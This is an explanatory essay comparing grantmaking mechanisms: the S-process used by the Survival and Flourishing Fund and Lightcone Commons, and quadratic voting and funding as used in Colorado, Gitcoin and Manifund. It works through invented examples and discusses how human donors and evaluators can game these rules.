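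Everyone also has the same 100 points to allocate, so the total is the same for a participant who finds every risk on the list alarming and one who finds none of them alarming.

A set of points also means little without a budget, because an evaluator may divide different budgets in different proportions. This would happen with the curves from the invented $10 million example, which are 12 − 2x for A (biological and cyber attacks), 10 − x for B (loss of control) and 4 − x for C (false information).

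| Budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| $10m | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| $20m | 30% | 50% | 20% |

A ranks first with the small budget and second with the larger ones, although the evaluator's opinion of A doesn't change. An organiser who asks for points should therefore state the budget and what other funders already spend on each item. Asking for the whole curve solves the problem more thoroughly, because it covers every budget.

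### How the S-process works

The S-process is a grantmaking procedure in which evaluators draw marginal-value curves and an algorithm turns them into grants. Its main user has been the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly directs money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the total for a late-2019 round at about $2 million. By 2025, the annual round had grown to almost $35 million.

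The "S" in "S-Process" stands for "simulation". Evaluators and the funder can use the curves to see where the money would go under many different choices, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

Tallinn chooses the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, and organisations apply for money. A separate group of trusted people, called speculators, can approve small early grants. Their approval also guarantees the application a place in the main round.

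Each evaluator then draws a curve for each application that seems worth considering. In the 2021 round, evaluators defined each curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. They could also draw a curve for holding the money until a later round.

Next, the software simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend their budgets. At each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever application has the highest marginal value on that evaluator's curves. As an application receives money, its marginal value falls and evaluators move on to others, until the budgets run out. An evaluator can't gain influence by doubling every curve, because only the order of the options matters.

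The funder sets the evaluators' budgets by drawing curves too, one for the marginal value of the money each evaluator directs. Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks that once an evaluator has y million, another million is worth 10 − y if it goes to the first evaluator and 8 − y if it goes to the second. The funder gives the first $6 million and the second $4 million, because the marginal values are then equal. The funder doesn't have to pick the best evaluator and follow only that one.

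The evaluators meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their curves based on what they learn from each other. The funder can also revise the curves that divide money among the evaluators, and in 2025 Tallinn could adjust the final grants as well.

How fast a curve falls can matter as much as how high it starts. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to a project at 10 units per million dollars and draws a straight line from there to zero at $1 million. If money is worth 5 units per million elsewhere, the project gets $500,000. If the applicant persuades the evaluator that it could use up to $2 million, the line falls half as fast and the grant doubles to $1 million. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they could use. Evaluators can guard against this by calculating the grants their curves imply at several budget sizes and asking whether they would really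 make them.

### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

When several people want the same project funded, each has a reason to let the others pay. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened the S-process to many funders in July 2026, says that donors all want to give last, because when others fund the shared projects, each donor has more money left for causes that only they care about.

The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. His *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains how the platform divides costs. Each funder ranks projects and says how much to give each one before moving on to the next. When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that both want to give.

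For example, suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one wants to give a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. Each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If one funder's budget were twice the other's, that funder would pay two-thirds of the first $100,000 and the other would pay one-third.

Funders can list evaluators as well as projects, and they split the cost of following an evaluator in the same way. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and watching debates. Choosing projects directly takes about 50 hours. No one can block anyone else's grants. Funders don't have to commit money in advance, but once they approve the final list they have two months to pay, and the platform bars those who don't pay from future rounds.

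Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, which makes it easier to spend weeks on the job. But the fee also rewards evaluators for telling funders what they want to hear. An evaluator who advises a funder to save the money earns nothing from that advice.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had tentatively offered about $5 million. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants.

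### Two evaluators with $5 million each

Ruth and Omar are hypothetical evaluators with $5 million each. Ruth's curves come from the running example. Omar is more worried about false information, and his curves are 2 − x for A, 6 − x for B and 12 − 2x for C. Ruth would fund A first and Omar would fund C first, but both also want money to go to B.

Under the bill-splitting rule, Omar's $5 million runs out when another million is worth 4 to him in both B and C. He then wants B to have $2 million and C to have $4 million. Ruth's money runs out when another million is worth about 6.7 to her, and she wants $2.67 million for A and $3.33 million for B. They split the first $2 million of B equally, and Ruth pays the remaining $1.33 million. Ruth therefore spends $2.67 million on A and $2.33 million on B, while Omar spends $1 million on B and $4 million on C.

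The fund could instead average the two sets of curves, counting negative values as zero, and give each dollar to the line with the highest average. A then gets $2.5 million, B $4.5 million and C $3 million. At that split, another million has an average value of 3.5 in each line.

The table compares these results with three others. The last two columns give the total value of each split according to Ruth's and Omar's true curves, again counting negative values as zero.

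| Rule | A | B | C | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the bill | $2.67m | $3.33m | $4m | 60.7 | 48.4 |
| Splitting the bill, Omar hides his interest in B | $2.33m | $2.67m | $5m | 53.7 | 49.4 |
| Taking turns | $2.5m | $3m | $4.5m | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| Each divides $5m without knowing about the other | $2.33m | $4m | $3.67m | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| Averaging the curves | $2.5m | $4.5m | $3m | 66.1 | 45.9 |

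Bill-splitting is not incentive-compatible, because Omar can gain by lying. If he reports that B has no value, all of his $5 million goes to C and Ruth has to fund B alone. The value to Omar, by his true curves, rises from 48.4 to 49.4, while the value to Ruth falls by 7.

Hiding interest works only if someone else will pay. If Ruth hid her interest in B while Omar answered honestly, B would get about $1.7 million and the value to Ruth would fall from 60.7 to 57. An evaluator needs a good idea of other people's curves to know when hiding will help. On Lightcone Commons, other evaluators and funders can see each evaluator's priorities by default, which makes this easier to work out.

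It also makes lying easier to spot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. However, that depends on what the evaluator has already said. Everyone would notice if Omar praised B in a meeting and then gave it nothing, but not if he had kept quiet about B from the start.

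If Ruth and Omar literally took turns, Omar would get most of the same advantage without lying. By the time he had put $4 million into C and turned to B, Ruth would already have put $2 million into B, so he would pay only $500,000 towards it. Splitting the bill makes him pay for half of the first $2 million even though he reaches B later.

Bill-splitting still gives B less than would be best for both evaluators. If each divided $5 million without knowing about the other, B would get $4 million, and both would be slightly better off than under bill-splitting. Once they saw this result, each would want to move some of their own money out of B, because each counts only their own benefit from B and ignores the other's. If both did so, both would be worse off. Projects that many evaluators like but few would fund first can get too little money for this reason.

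Averaging gives B the most, but it is easier to manipulate than bill-splitting. If Omar multiplied all his numbers by ten, averaging would give A $0.8 million, B $4.3 million and C $4.9 million. Bill-splitting would give the same result as before, because the order of his preferences would not change. Anyone who averages curves should first rescale them so that evaluators who use larger numbers don't have more influence.

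### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

SFF uses both approaches. In 2025 it had twelve evaluators: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, for work against concentrations of power, and three in the Fairness Track, for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people. It also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves averaged everyone's, weighted to give each person equal influence.

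SFF recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. The Main Track accounted for $14.97 million of this and the simulated evaluator for $3.58 million. The Freedom Track accounted for $13.99 million and the Fairness Track for $1.8 million, though SFF had expected each to recommend $2–4 million. The estimates did not bind the funder, who decided during the round how much to defer to each evaluator.

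The table shows four of the 88 recommendations. The first two are for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit, and AI Safety Camp, which helps people start doing safety research. FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI are research organisations.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
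| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

MIRI and AI Safety Camp got nothing from the simulated average. The Freedom Track supplied 97% of MIRI's recommendation and all of AI Safety Camp's. By contrast, nearly three-quarters of FAR AI's money came from the average. Of the 88 recommendations, 30 came entirely from a single track.

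These figures are weaker evidence of the evaluators' opinions than they look. The simulated average had only about a tenth of the money, so it may have given MIRI nothing because the Freedom Track had already given MIRI plenty. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was one of the six Main Track evaluators, and the 2021 round's rules barred evaluators from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest. This may partly explain the Main Track's small figure for MIRI.

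Matching pledges further complicate the figures. About $9.7 million of the recommendations depended on the organisations raising money elsewhere. Applicants could choose how much SFF would add to each outside dollar, and the algorithm raised the evaluations of those who accepted a matching pledge, to account for the outside money. FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI both chose the lowest rate, 25 cents per outside dollar. FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to claim its full pledge of $719,000. The simulated average may have favoured these two organisations partly because each SFF dollar would come with four outside dollars.

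The grants don't rank risks either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that about 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, but the evaluators did not necessarily consider AI twelve times as important. They could fund only the organisations in the round, and a cause gets less money if it has few good applicants or if other donors already cover it. A project may also get a large grant only because it can use a lot of money before additional funding would do as much good elsewhere.

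### Champions or the average

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them want to fund. It warns readers that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

The case for having evaluators divide a budget is strongest when one evaluator knows something that the others don't. Suppose one of six evaluators understands a new line of research and correctly values the next million at 12, while the other five barely know the field and value it at 2. The average is about 3.7. If money is worth 4 elsewhere, a funder who follows the average gives the project nothing and misses an excellent grant. This could happen often in safety research, which contains many untested ideas that few people can judge.

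But an evaluator may also be excited about a project by mistake. Suppose the next million given to a project is really worth 5, and six evaluators estimate that value with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The average of their estimates has a typical error of about 0.8, but the highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. The evaluator who made it would fund this project ahead of one that everyone correctly values at 7. The more evaluators there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly overrates any given project, and the problem is worst for projects that are hardest to judge.

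Evaluators who overrate a project can do only limited damage, because they can spend only their own budgets on it. Discussion before evaluators submit their final curves should also correct some mistakes, as long as the critics have looked at the project and the enthusiast listens. A funder can ask what the enthusiast knows that the others don't. If the answer is specific and the others find it hard to dispute, the funder has a good reason to trust the enthusiast over the average.

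Harmful projects are harder to deal with. Suppose Omar thinks that every million dollars spent on A does 5 units of harm. Under bill-splitting, A still gets $2.67 million, because Ruth pays for all of it and Omar's objection has no effect. If the fund instead averaged the curves, including Omar's negative values, A would get about $0.94 million. This problem is the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group does whatever its most optimistic member wants, even if the others are right to object.

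SFF lets evaluators publicly object to a recommendation, but the grant can still be paid. In 2025, at least two evaluators objected to the $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio. The simulated average contributed $108,000 of this, so averaging does not reliably stop controversial grants either.

Evaluators can disagree about values without either being mistaken. Ruth and Omar may agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much false information matters compared with loss of control. Bill-splitting gives each of them control of half the money. Averaging produces a higher total value, 112 against 109, but only if a unit on Ruth's curves is worth the same as a unit on Omar's, which no measurement can establish.

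A funder can combine the two approaches, as SFF did when it let the simulated average allocate about a tenth of the money. I would be more comfortable if the average decided a larger share of the funding for projects that could do harm, since an enthusiast's mistake there does more damage than wasting the grant.

### Complaints about the 2026 round

SFF planned to give out $20–40 million across its 2026 rounds. Before Tallinn decided on the grants, one of the evaluators published a detailed criticism, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The evaluator considered the grants "moderately good" and guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Most of the complaints were about how SFF ran the process, and the evaluator still found the basic idea attractive.

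The main complaint was about time. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took this evaluator much longer. One task was to rate 150–200 applications for interest in an hour, which leaves about 20 seconds for each. The applications were so long that the evaluator read none in full, and reported that others often relied on AI summaries.

The sums involved make this a serious problem. In 2025, SFF recommended about $2.9 million in grants per evaluator. If each evaluator worked 30 hours, that would be about $95,000 in grants per hour of work. A small improvement in the grants would therefore cover the cost of paying for more hours of evaluation.

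Some curves also misstated what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them for some applicants after the critic objected. Another participant replied to the critic that they might be this evaluator. They said the limit had made more sense in context, but they endorsed the criticism as a whole. The critic also suspected that several evaluators had kept the default settings for matching pledges without understanding them.

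A limit like this could distort the grants without anyone noticing, because the algorithm processes careless and considered numbers the same way. Software could catch many such errors by showing evaluators in plain words what each curve implies, such as "you would give this group nothing after its first $1.7 million", and having them confirm it.

The critic also argues that SFF loses too much knowledge between rounds. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, and most evaluators are new to grantmaking. The critic made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, which compares the S-process with an ordinary foundation. A foundation's permanent staff can get to know an organisation over several years, make private grants, and offer money on condition that it changes its plans.

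The organisers disputed some of this, replying that 3–6 of the 6–12 evaluators in a round have usually served before, and that paid staff and the 30–40 speculators carry knowledge from one year to the next. They said that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50. They also warned that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort proposals. The critic had reported that the software regularly deleted notes. The organisers found four such cases in their records and offered to restore the text.

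The reply about returning evaluators only partly answers the complaint. Someone who evaluated an organisation two years ago may remember it well but has no duty to check what it did with the money. The organisers also confirmed that the number of proposals had grown by about two-thirds while the required work was otherwise the same, which supports the complaint about time.

Mowshowitz, who also took part in the 2026 round, called the specific criticisms valid but remained positive about the process overall. Mowshowitz has always spent more than the official 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time in 2026 despite having evaluated many of the applicants before. Mowshowitz wrote that with more than 200 applications, "the process was clearly breaking down". This admission carries some weight because it comes from a supporter. Mowshowitz is also an evaluator for Lightcone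 Commons, which gives him a financial interest in the S-process doing well.

Lightcone Commons changes several things that the critic and Mowshowitz complained about. Evaluators can stick to the fields they know and ignore other applications. They can keep their priorities from one round to the next and update them every three months, and in later rounds they will see comments that earlier evaluators chose to share. Habryka believes that this can preserve more knowledge than a large foundation does, but concedes that it is "pretty unproven". If evaluators specialise, though, they may all overlook a project in an unpopular field.

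In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, the critic questioned Habryka's claim that the S-process helps funders avoid con artists, since evaluators who compete for a funder's trust have a reason to say what the funder wants to hear. Habryka answered that the evaluators also criticise each other. Foundation staff share a reputation, which gives them a reason to present a united front to the donor, whereas evaluators with different worldviews have a reason to point out each other's mistakes. Both effects seem likely, and their relative strength probably depends on whether the funder reads the criticism or only the recommendations.

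A foundation can also decide that a project should exist and then look for people to run it, which a temporary evaluator can't easily do. One commenter on the earlier essay, who was trying to create projects in reproductive genetics, reported that each such grant took days or even months of work, which is easy to waste without a promise of money. Lightcone Commons lets funders give chosen people a budget to spend immediately, and the next round can repay that budget if evaluators support the same project. Another commenter suggested that similar schemes could do part of this work, but the first commenter replied that the budgets were too small for biology, where a project may need hundreds of thousands of dollars.

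## Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

People who divide 100 points can often gain by putting all of them on one item, because the last point costs no more than the first. Quadratic voting makes each extra vote on the same item more expensive. Participants receive a budget of credits, and n votes on one item cost n² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. Quadratic funding applies the same arithmetic to donations, using a matching pool that adds more to a project with many donors than to one with a few large gifts.

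### Why the cost is squared

In quadratic voting, n votes cost n² credits. Going from nine votes to ten therefore costs 19 credits, and in general each additional vote costs about twice the number already bought. If each vote is worth v credits to a voter, the voter keeps buying until the next vote costs v, which happens when n is about v/2. The number of votes is therefore proportional to how much the voter cares. Other pricing rules break this proportionality. If every vote cost the same, the voter would spend everything on a single favourite. If n votes cost n³ credits, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

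For example, a voter with 100 credits who thinks that loss of control matters a third more than false information would buy 8 votes for loss of control and 6 for false information, which cost 64 and 36 credits.

Quadratic voting also limits exaggeration, because each extra vote for a risk takes more credits than the last. In the earlier example, one of ten experts could move about $670,000 of the $10 million fund to B by putting all 100 points on it. Suppose each expert has 100 credits instead, the other nine spread theirs evenly, and the fund divides its money in proportion to votes. The same expert could then move only about $400,000.

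This reasoning assumes that one more vote has the same chance of changing the result whoever casts it and whatever it is for. Voters who expect an item to win anyway do better to spend their credits elsewhere, so a low total may only show that everyone thought the item was safe. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl showed in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that voters do not all have the same chance of changing the result, but that the resulting loss shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Their proof is for large groups whose members pay for votes with money, which has other uses, so it offers little reassurance about a panel of twelve experts spending free credits.

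Quadratic voting also requires voters to decide separately. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates what two colluding voters can gain in a funding programme run by Optimism, a blockchain network. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and each cares about only one project, but not the same one. Voting alone, each buys 10 votes for their favourite. If both instead spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14 votes, a gain of 41% without either voter spending more credits.

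### The Colorado House's vote on spending bills

In spring 2019 the Colorado legislature had about $40 million to spend on a backlog of more than 100 bills that together would have cost over $120 million. The year before, each Democrat in the state's House of Representatives had cast 15 equal votes for 15 bills. Chris Hansen, who later chaired the House Appropriations Committee, told The Colorado Sun (2019) that this had produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly the same support.

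For 2019, Hansen tried quadratic voting after a friend from graduate school suggested it and put Hansen in touch with Weyl. House Democrats voted anonymously by computer, and the software did most of the arithmetic. A bill on the gender pay gap came first, and health care bills took five of the top ten places. Hansen reported a clearer signal than before. The tallies showed that members gave some extra votes to their own bills but did not use their whole budget on them.

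Whether the vote improved the spending is less clear. Party leaders still decided much of the final list and funded some low-ranked bills they considered too important to drop. Two of the session's most significant proposals, including one to legalise sports betting, also got few votes. Hansen thought members had correctly guessed that these would go ahead regardless. If so, the vote worked as a guide to spending the spare money but would be misleading as a ranking of importance.

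The Senate's Democrats ranked their favourite bills. Their appropriations chair, Rachel Zenzinger, thought this reached a similar outcome more simply. Nobody can test that, because the two chambers had different members, and House members, who may not have known the Senate's bills well, mostly picked bills that had started in the House.

The practice ended in its original form in January 2024, when a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke the state's open-meetings law, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*. RadicalxChange is a foundation that promotes quadratic voting and helped run the 2019 poll. Goodland (2024) reported in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that House Democrats had a new process in place by that spring. In a public body, secret votes protect members from pressure but stop citizens from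 seeing how their representatives set priorities.

### Comparisons with rating scales

In a study published in 2017, David Quarfoot and colleagues surveyed thousands of Americans on policy issues. On an ordinary rating scale, answers piled up at the two extremes and in the middle. Quadratic votes on the same issues formed a smoother hump, with fewer people at the extremes. This difference is expected when stronger opinions use up more of a person's vote credits, and it doesn't show which set of answers was closer to the truth.

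In 2021, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people online to rate social causes or to vote on them quadratically, and compared the answers with how participants divided real donations among charities working on those causes. The quadratic votes matched the donations better when participants had enough voting credits.

Both studies compared quadratic voting with a scale on which people can rate everything highly, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the quadratic cost and how much from having a limited budget. A simpler method keeps the limited budget but makes every vote use the same number of credits. In a survey described in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 75% of respondents preferred this method to ranking, and 19% preferred ranking. It may be good enough for a small panel.

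### Why quadratic funding can reach the efficient amount

A published test for dangerous AI capabilities helps many people whether or not they paid for it. Economists call such things public goods. Private donors give too little to them because each counts only their own benefit.

*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed a matching rule to correct this. If donor i gives c_i, and S is the sum of the square roots of all the gifts to a project, the project receives F = S². The matching pool pays the difference between F and the total of the gifts.

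1. Let V_i(F) be what the project is worth to person i, in dollars, when it has F. Funding should continue until one more dollar adds exactly $1 of value across everyone, so the marginal values V_i′(F) should add up to 1.
2. Without matching, donors stop giving when another dollar to the project is worth only $1 to them personally. If 100 people benefit equally, that dollar is still worth $100 to the group, so the project has far too little.
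3. With matching, a small increase in c_i raises √c_i by 1/(2√c_i) per dollar. F is the square of S, so it rises by 2S times as much, or S/√c_i per dollar given.
4. A selfish donor stops when the personal benefit of another dollar given falls to $1, so V_i′(F) × S/√c_i = 1. This means that V_i′(F) = √c_i/S.
5. Adding this up over all donors gives S/S = 1, which is the efficient condition from the first step.

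Suppose 100 people each give $1. S is then 100, and a small extra gift raises the project's funding by 100 times the amount of the gift. Each donor therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only one cent to them, at which point the 100 donors together value that dollar at $1.

Matching funds are limited, so Buterin and colleagues suggest paying every project the same fraction of its full match. If the fraction is a half, funding stops when another dollar would still produce about $2 of value. Every project is underfunded to the same degree, so the split between projects stays roughly right.

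### Altruists and people outside the donor pool

Step 4 assumes that donors are selfish. A donor to AI safety may care about everyone the work protects, and the rule then counts the same benefit once for each such donor.

Quadratic funding can be biased toward a project solely because more people have heard of it. Suppose two projects would do equal good, but 100 pure altruists know about one and only four know about the other. With an unlimited matching pool, quadratic funding keeps funding the better-known project until another dollar does one cent's worth of good, but stops funding the other when another dollar would still do 25 cents' worth.

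The opposite error occurs when a project benefits people outside the donor pool, and the project gets too little money. An engineered pandemic could kill people in every country, but very few people would ever give to a fund for preventing one. If selfish donors make up 1% of those who would benefit, and everyone benefits equally, funding stops when another dollar would still do $100 of good. A project that harms outsiders gets too much money for the same reason, and nothing ensures that these errors cancel out.

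Buterin and colleagues also consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If 100 people each gave $1 for a project and 20 each gave $1 against it, S would be 80 and the total would fall from $10,000 to $6,400. This gives critics some power over potentially harmful projects, which they lack when each evaluator spends their own budget. But it helps only people who take part, and a small group could use it to pursue a grudge.

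### An example with a limited pool

In this invented example, each of the three lines of work raises $100. Line A, which defends against biological and cyber attacks, gets four gifts of $25. Line B, which aims to prevent loss of control, gets one gift of $100. Line C, which counters false information, gets a hundred gifts of $1. The square roots of A's gifts add up to 4 × 5 = 20, and 20 squared is 400, so A receives $400 in total, including a $300 match.

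| Line | Gifts | Match from an unlimited pool | Match from a $5,100 pool | The same pool, after B's donor cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 × $1 | $9,900 | $4,950 | $2,512 |
| A | 4 × $25 | $300 | $150 | $76 |
| B | 1 × $100 | $0 | $0 | $2,512 |

The full matches add up to $10,200, so a pool of $5,100 pays half of each. In the last column, B's donor has opened 100 false accounts and given $1 from each. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants. The donor still spends only $100, and the extra match comes out of what A and C would have received.

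A limited matching pool also gives donors a reason to misstate their preferences. A commenter on Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) described three donors with $1 each and a $3 pool, divided in proportion to S². One donor gives to Y and another to Z. The third likes X and Y equally and thinks Z is useless. Giving the whole dollar to Y would send X and Y together $2.40 of the pool, compared with about $2.32 if the third donor split it evenly between them, because concentrated support takes more of the match away from Z. The effect is small when each project gets only a small share of the pool.

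### Results from Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that began with open-source software, has used quadratic funding more than anyone else. Gitcoin (2026) reports distributing over $60 million through its grants programme. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) explains that each round has a fixed set of projects, which staff vet by hand, and a fixed pool, usually of $50,000–$200,000.

In *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum and co-inventor of quadratic funding, compared an early Gitcoin round with the Ethereum Foundation's own grants. The foundation had spent overwhelmingly on technology, but Gitcoin's donors put an education project in second place, and Buterin concluded that the foundation had been undervaluing such work. This suggests that a crowd can notice things a committee misses, although Buterin was judging a method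 he had helped invent, and his test was whether the results looked sensible.

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied donor behavior in Gitcoin's data. Donors tended to spread small gifts over many projects, which raises the match the formula requires, and the matching pools ran out early in the rounds. Once a pool has run out, a new gift mostly moves matching money from one project to another.

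Pasquini also found a significant amount of reciprocal backing, in which people support each other's projects. They have a strong incentive to do this. If a project has 20 donors of $1 each, another $1 from a new donor raises the full match by $40. Two leaders of such projects can swap $1 gifts and each gain $40 in matching funds, before any scaling to fit the pool. Some of this backing may be innocent, since people who work in the same field often admire each other's work.

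Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) describes a more recent round in which 744 donors gave $28,890 to 103 projects and sponsors provided an $80,000 pool. The average donation was about $10. Almost three-quarters of the money therefore came from the sponsors, and the donors mainly directed where it went.

### Results from EA Community Choice

In 2024 the charitable funding platform Manifund ran a $200,000 quadratic funding round for projects in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. An anonymous donor supplied the money. Manifund set aside $100,000 for participants to donate, giving them $100–$800 each, with more for people who had been active in the movement. It used the other $100,000 for matching. One commenter reported that the money for participants ran out within hours.

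The match in Manifund's *EA Community Choice* paid $99,230 to 54 projects, but four of them received nearly two-thirds of the money and half received less than $500 each.

| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure (runs the forum LessWrong) | $24,628 |
| Act I (studies how groups of AIs and people interact) | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute (works to end factory farming) | $10,071 |
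| MATS (trains AI safety researchers) | $1,501 |
| WhiteBox Research (a fellowship on understanding how AI models work) | $575 |
| An AI governance YouTube channel | $56 |

Act I received about ten times as much as MATS, but participants didn't necessarily think its work was ten times as valuable. Squaring exaggerates differences in support. If every gift is the same size, a project with three times as many donors as another gets a match about nine times as large. Participants may also have thought that MATS, a large programme with other funders, didn't need their money.

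Manifund suggested that people reward projects according to how much value they had personally got from them. This fits the theory behind quadratic funding, which assumes donors consider only their own benefit. People also know more about what has helped them than about a stranger's plans. But this approach measures past benefit, and a funder needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve.

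One commenter, who arrived too late for the free money but gave from an existing account, was also influenced more than expected by a wish to encourage volunteers, and sometimes gave so that a small project would get at least something. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a participant describes going through the projects with a partner over "a couple of fun date nights" to allocate $600, and publishing their notes. The notes may be more useful to another funder than the gifts, because they explain the choices.

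### The pull of popular projects

Showing donors the running totals encourages them to give to projects that are already popular. Suppose a donor thinks two projects are equally good, and one has 20 supporters while the other has 10, all of whom gave $1. Another $1 from this donor would raise the full match by $40 for the first project and by $20 for the second, so the donor would do more good, in their own view, by giving to the first.

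The arithmetic can also confuse participants. A reply to Manifund's announcement advised giving $X to one organisation for every $1 to another if the first was X times as effective. If others support both equally, the right ratio is closer to X² to 1, because the extra match per dollar falls only with the square root of the gift. Someone who thinks one organisation is twice as effective should therefore give it about four times as much, so following the advice would have understated a strong preference.

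### Defences and what they cost honest donors

Quadratic rules become cheap to attack if anyone can open several accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed votes from five online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. On the Uniswap exchange, an attacker with many false accounts could match the honest vote with about $75,000 under quadratic voting, roughly 4,000 times less than under one vote per token. The calculation assumes that honest voters do not react and that nobody checks identities.

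Identity checks are therefore the first defence. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes Gitcoin's version, Passport, which asks users to link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens. This takes little effort for a regular user but is an obstacle for someone who wants to give $1 once or avoids social media. Losing these donors matters more in quadratic funding than in ordinary fundraising. If a check turned away half of the hundred $1 donors in the example, C's full match would fall by about three-quarters, from $9,900 to $2,450.

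Manifund relied mostly on trust, though it also looked for suspicious sign-ups, made donations public and did not let participants withdraw the money for themselves. One of its organisers suggested that future participants might have to put in $10 of their own, which they would lose if they lied about their qualifications.

Paying a smaller fraction of the match also makes fraud less profitable, but it reduces the match for honest projects too. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if the fraction is 10%, a cheat needs more than 10 false accounts to profit, and doubles the money with 20. Giveth instead capped each project's match at 7% of the pool, or $5,600, which limits the damage from one fraudulent project but also limits the match for a genuinely popular one.

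The match in quadratic funding is a sum over pairs of donors, where two people who give c_i and c_j to the same project add 2√(c_i c_j). Buterin later proposed pairwise limits, which multiply the amount each pair adds by M/(M + t), a factor that falls as the pair's joint giving grows. Here t is the sum of √(c_i c_j) over every project that both support, and M is a limit that the organiser chooses.

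Pairwise limits work well against two accounts that repeatedly give to the same projects, but badly against a hundred accounts that each give $1 once. If M is $5 in the example, the match for the fake accounts falls only from $9,900 to $8,250, while the match for the four honest $25 donors falls from $300 to $50. Pairwise limits therefore need an identity check to keep down the number of accounts.

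Organisers can also discount donors who seem to be linked, and Gitcoin has used a formula that treats people with similar giving patterns as partly the same donor. In the strictest version, the organiser adds up each linked group's gifts before taking the square root, so a hundred false accounts count as one donor of $100 and earn no match. But if C's hundred honest donors belonged to four groups of 25, they would count as four donors of $25 each, and their match would fall from $9,900 to $300. This would especially affect AI safety researchers, because many of them share employers, training programmes and online forums.

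Collusion among real people is harder to stop but also harder to sustain. Buterin and colleagues describe 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project, receive $1 million at a 10% match and share it equally. Each profits by $9,000, but a member who secretly gives nothing still collects $9,801 and ends up $801 better off. The scheme should fail unless members can check on each other. Making donations public, as Manifund did, helps outsiders notice such schemes but also lets members confirm that everyone paid.

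### The search for an AI safety round

Nobody appears to have run a quadratic funding round devoted to AI safety in 2025 or 2026. In June 2026 Gitcoin announced that it was leaning towards work on harms from AI, including job losses and the power of a few large companies. The nearest thing to an AI safety round is one supporter's proposal, made in reply, to use quadratic funding for "the AI displacement movement", which is mainly about people losing their jobs.

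Gitcoin was by then moving away from its old format. Its October 2025 round ran quadratic funding alongside other methods (Gitcoin, *Announcing*, 2025). Mathilda DV.eth (2026), in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, then proposed replacing the large general rounds with smaller campaigns on defensive technology, with selected entrants, explicit criteria and possibly a council of experts. By the middle of 2026 the plan had changed again, and MathildaDV (2026), in *Gitcoin DAO*, reported that funding would shift towards local jobs, mutual aid and physical spaces. These changes seem to be due as much to Gitcoin's search for a new purpose as to any failure of the quadratic funding formula.

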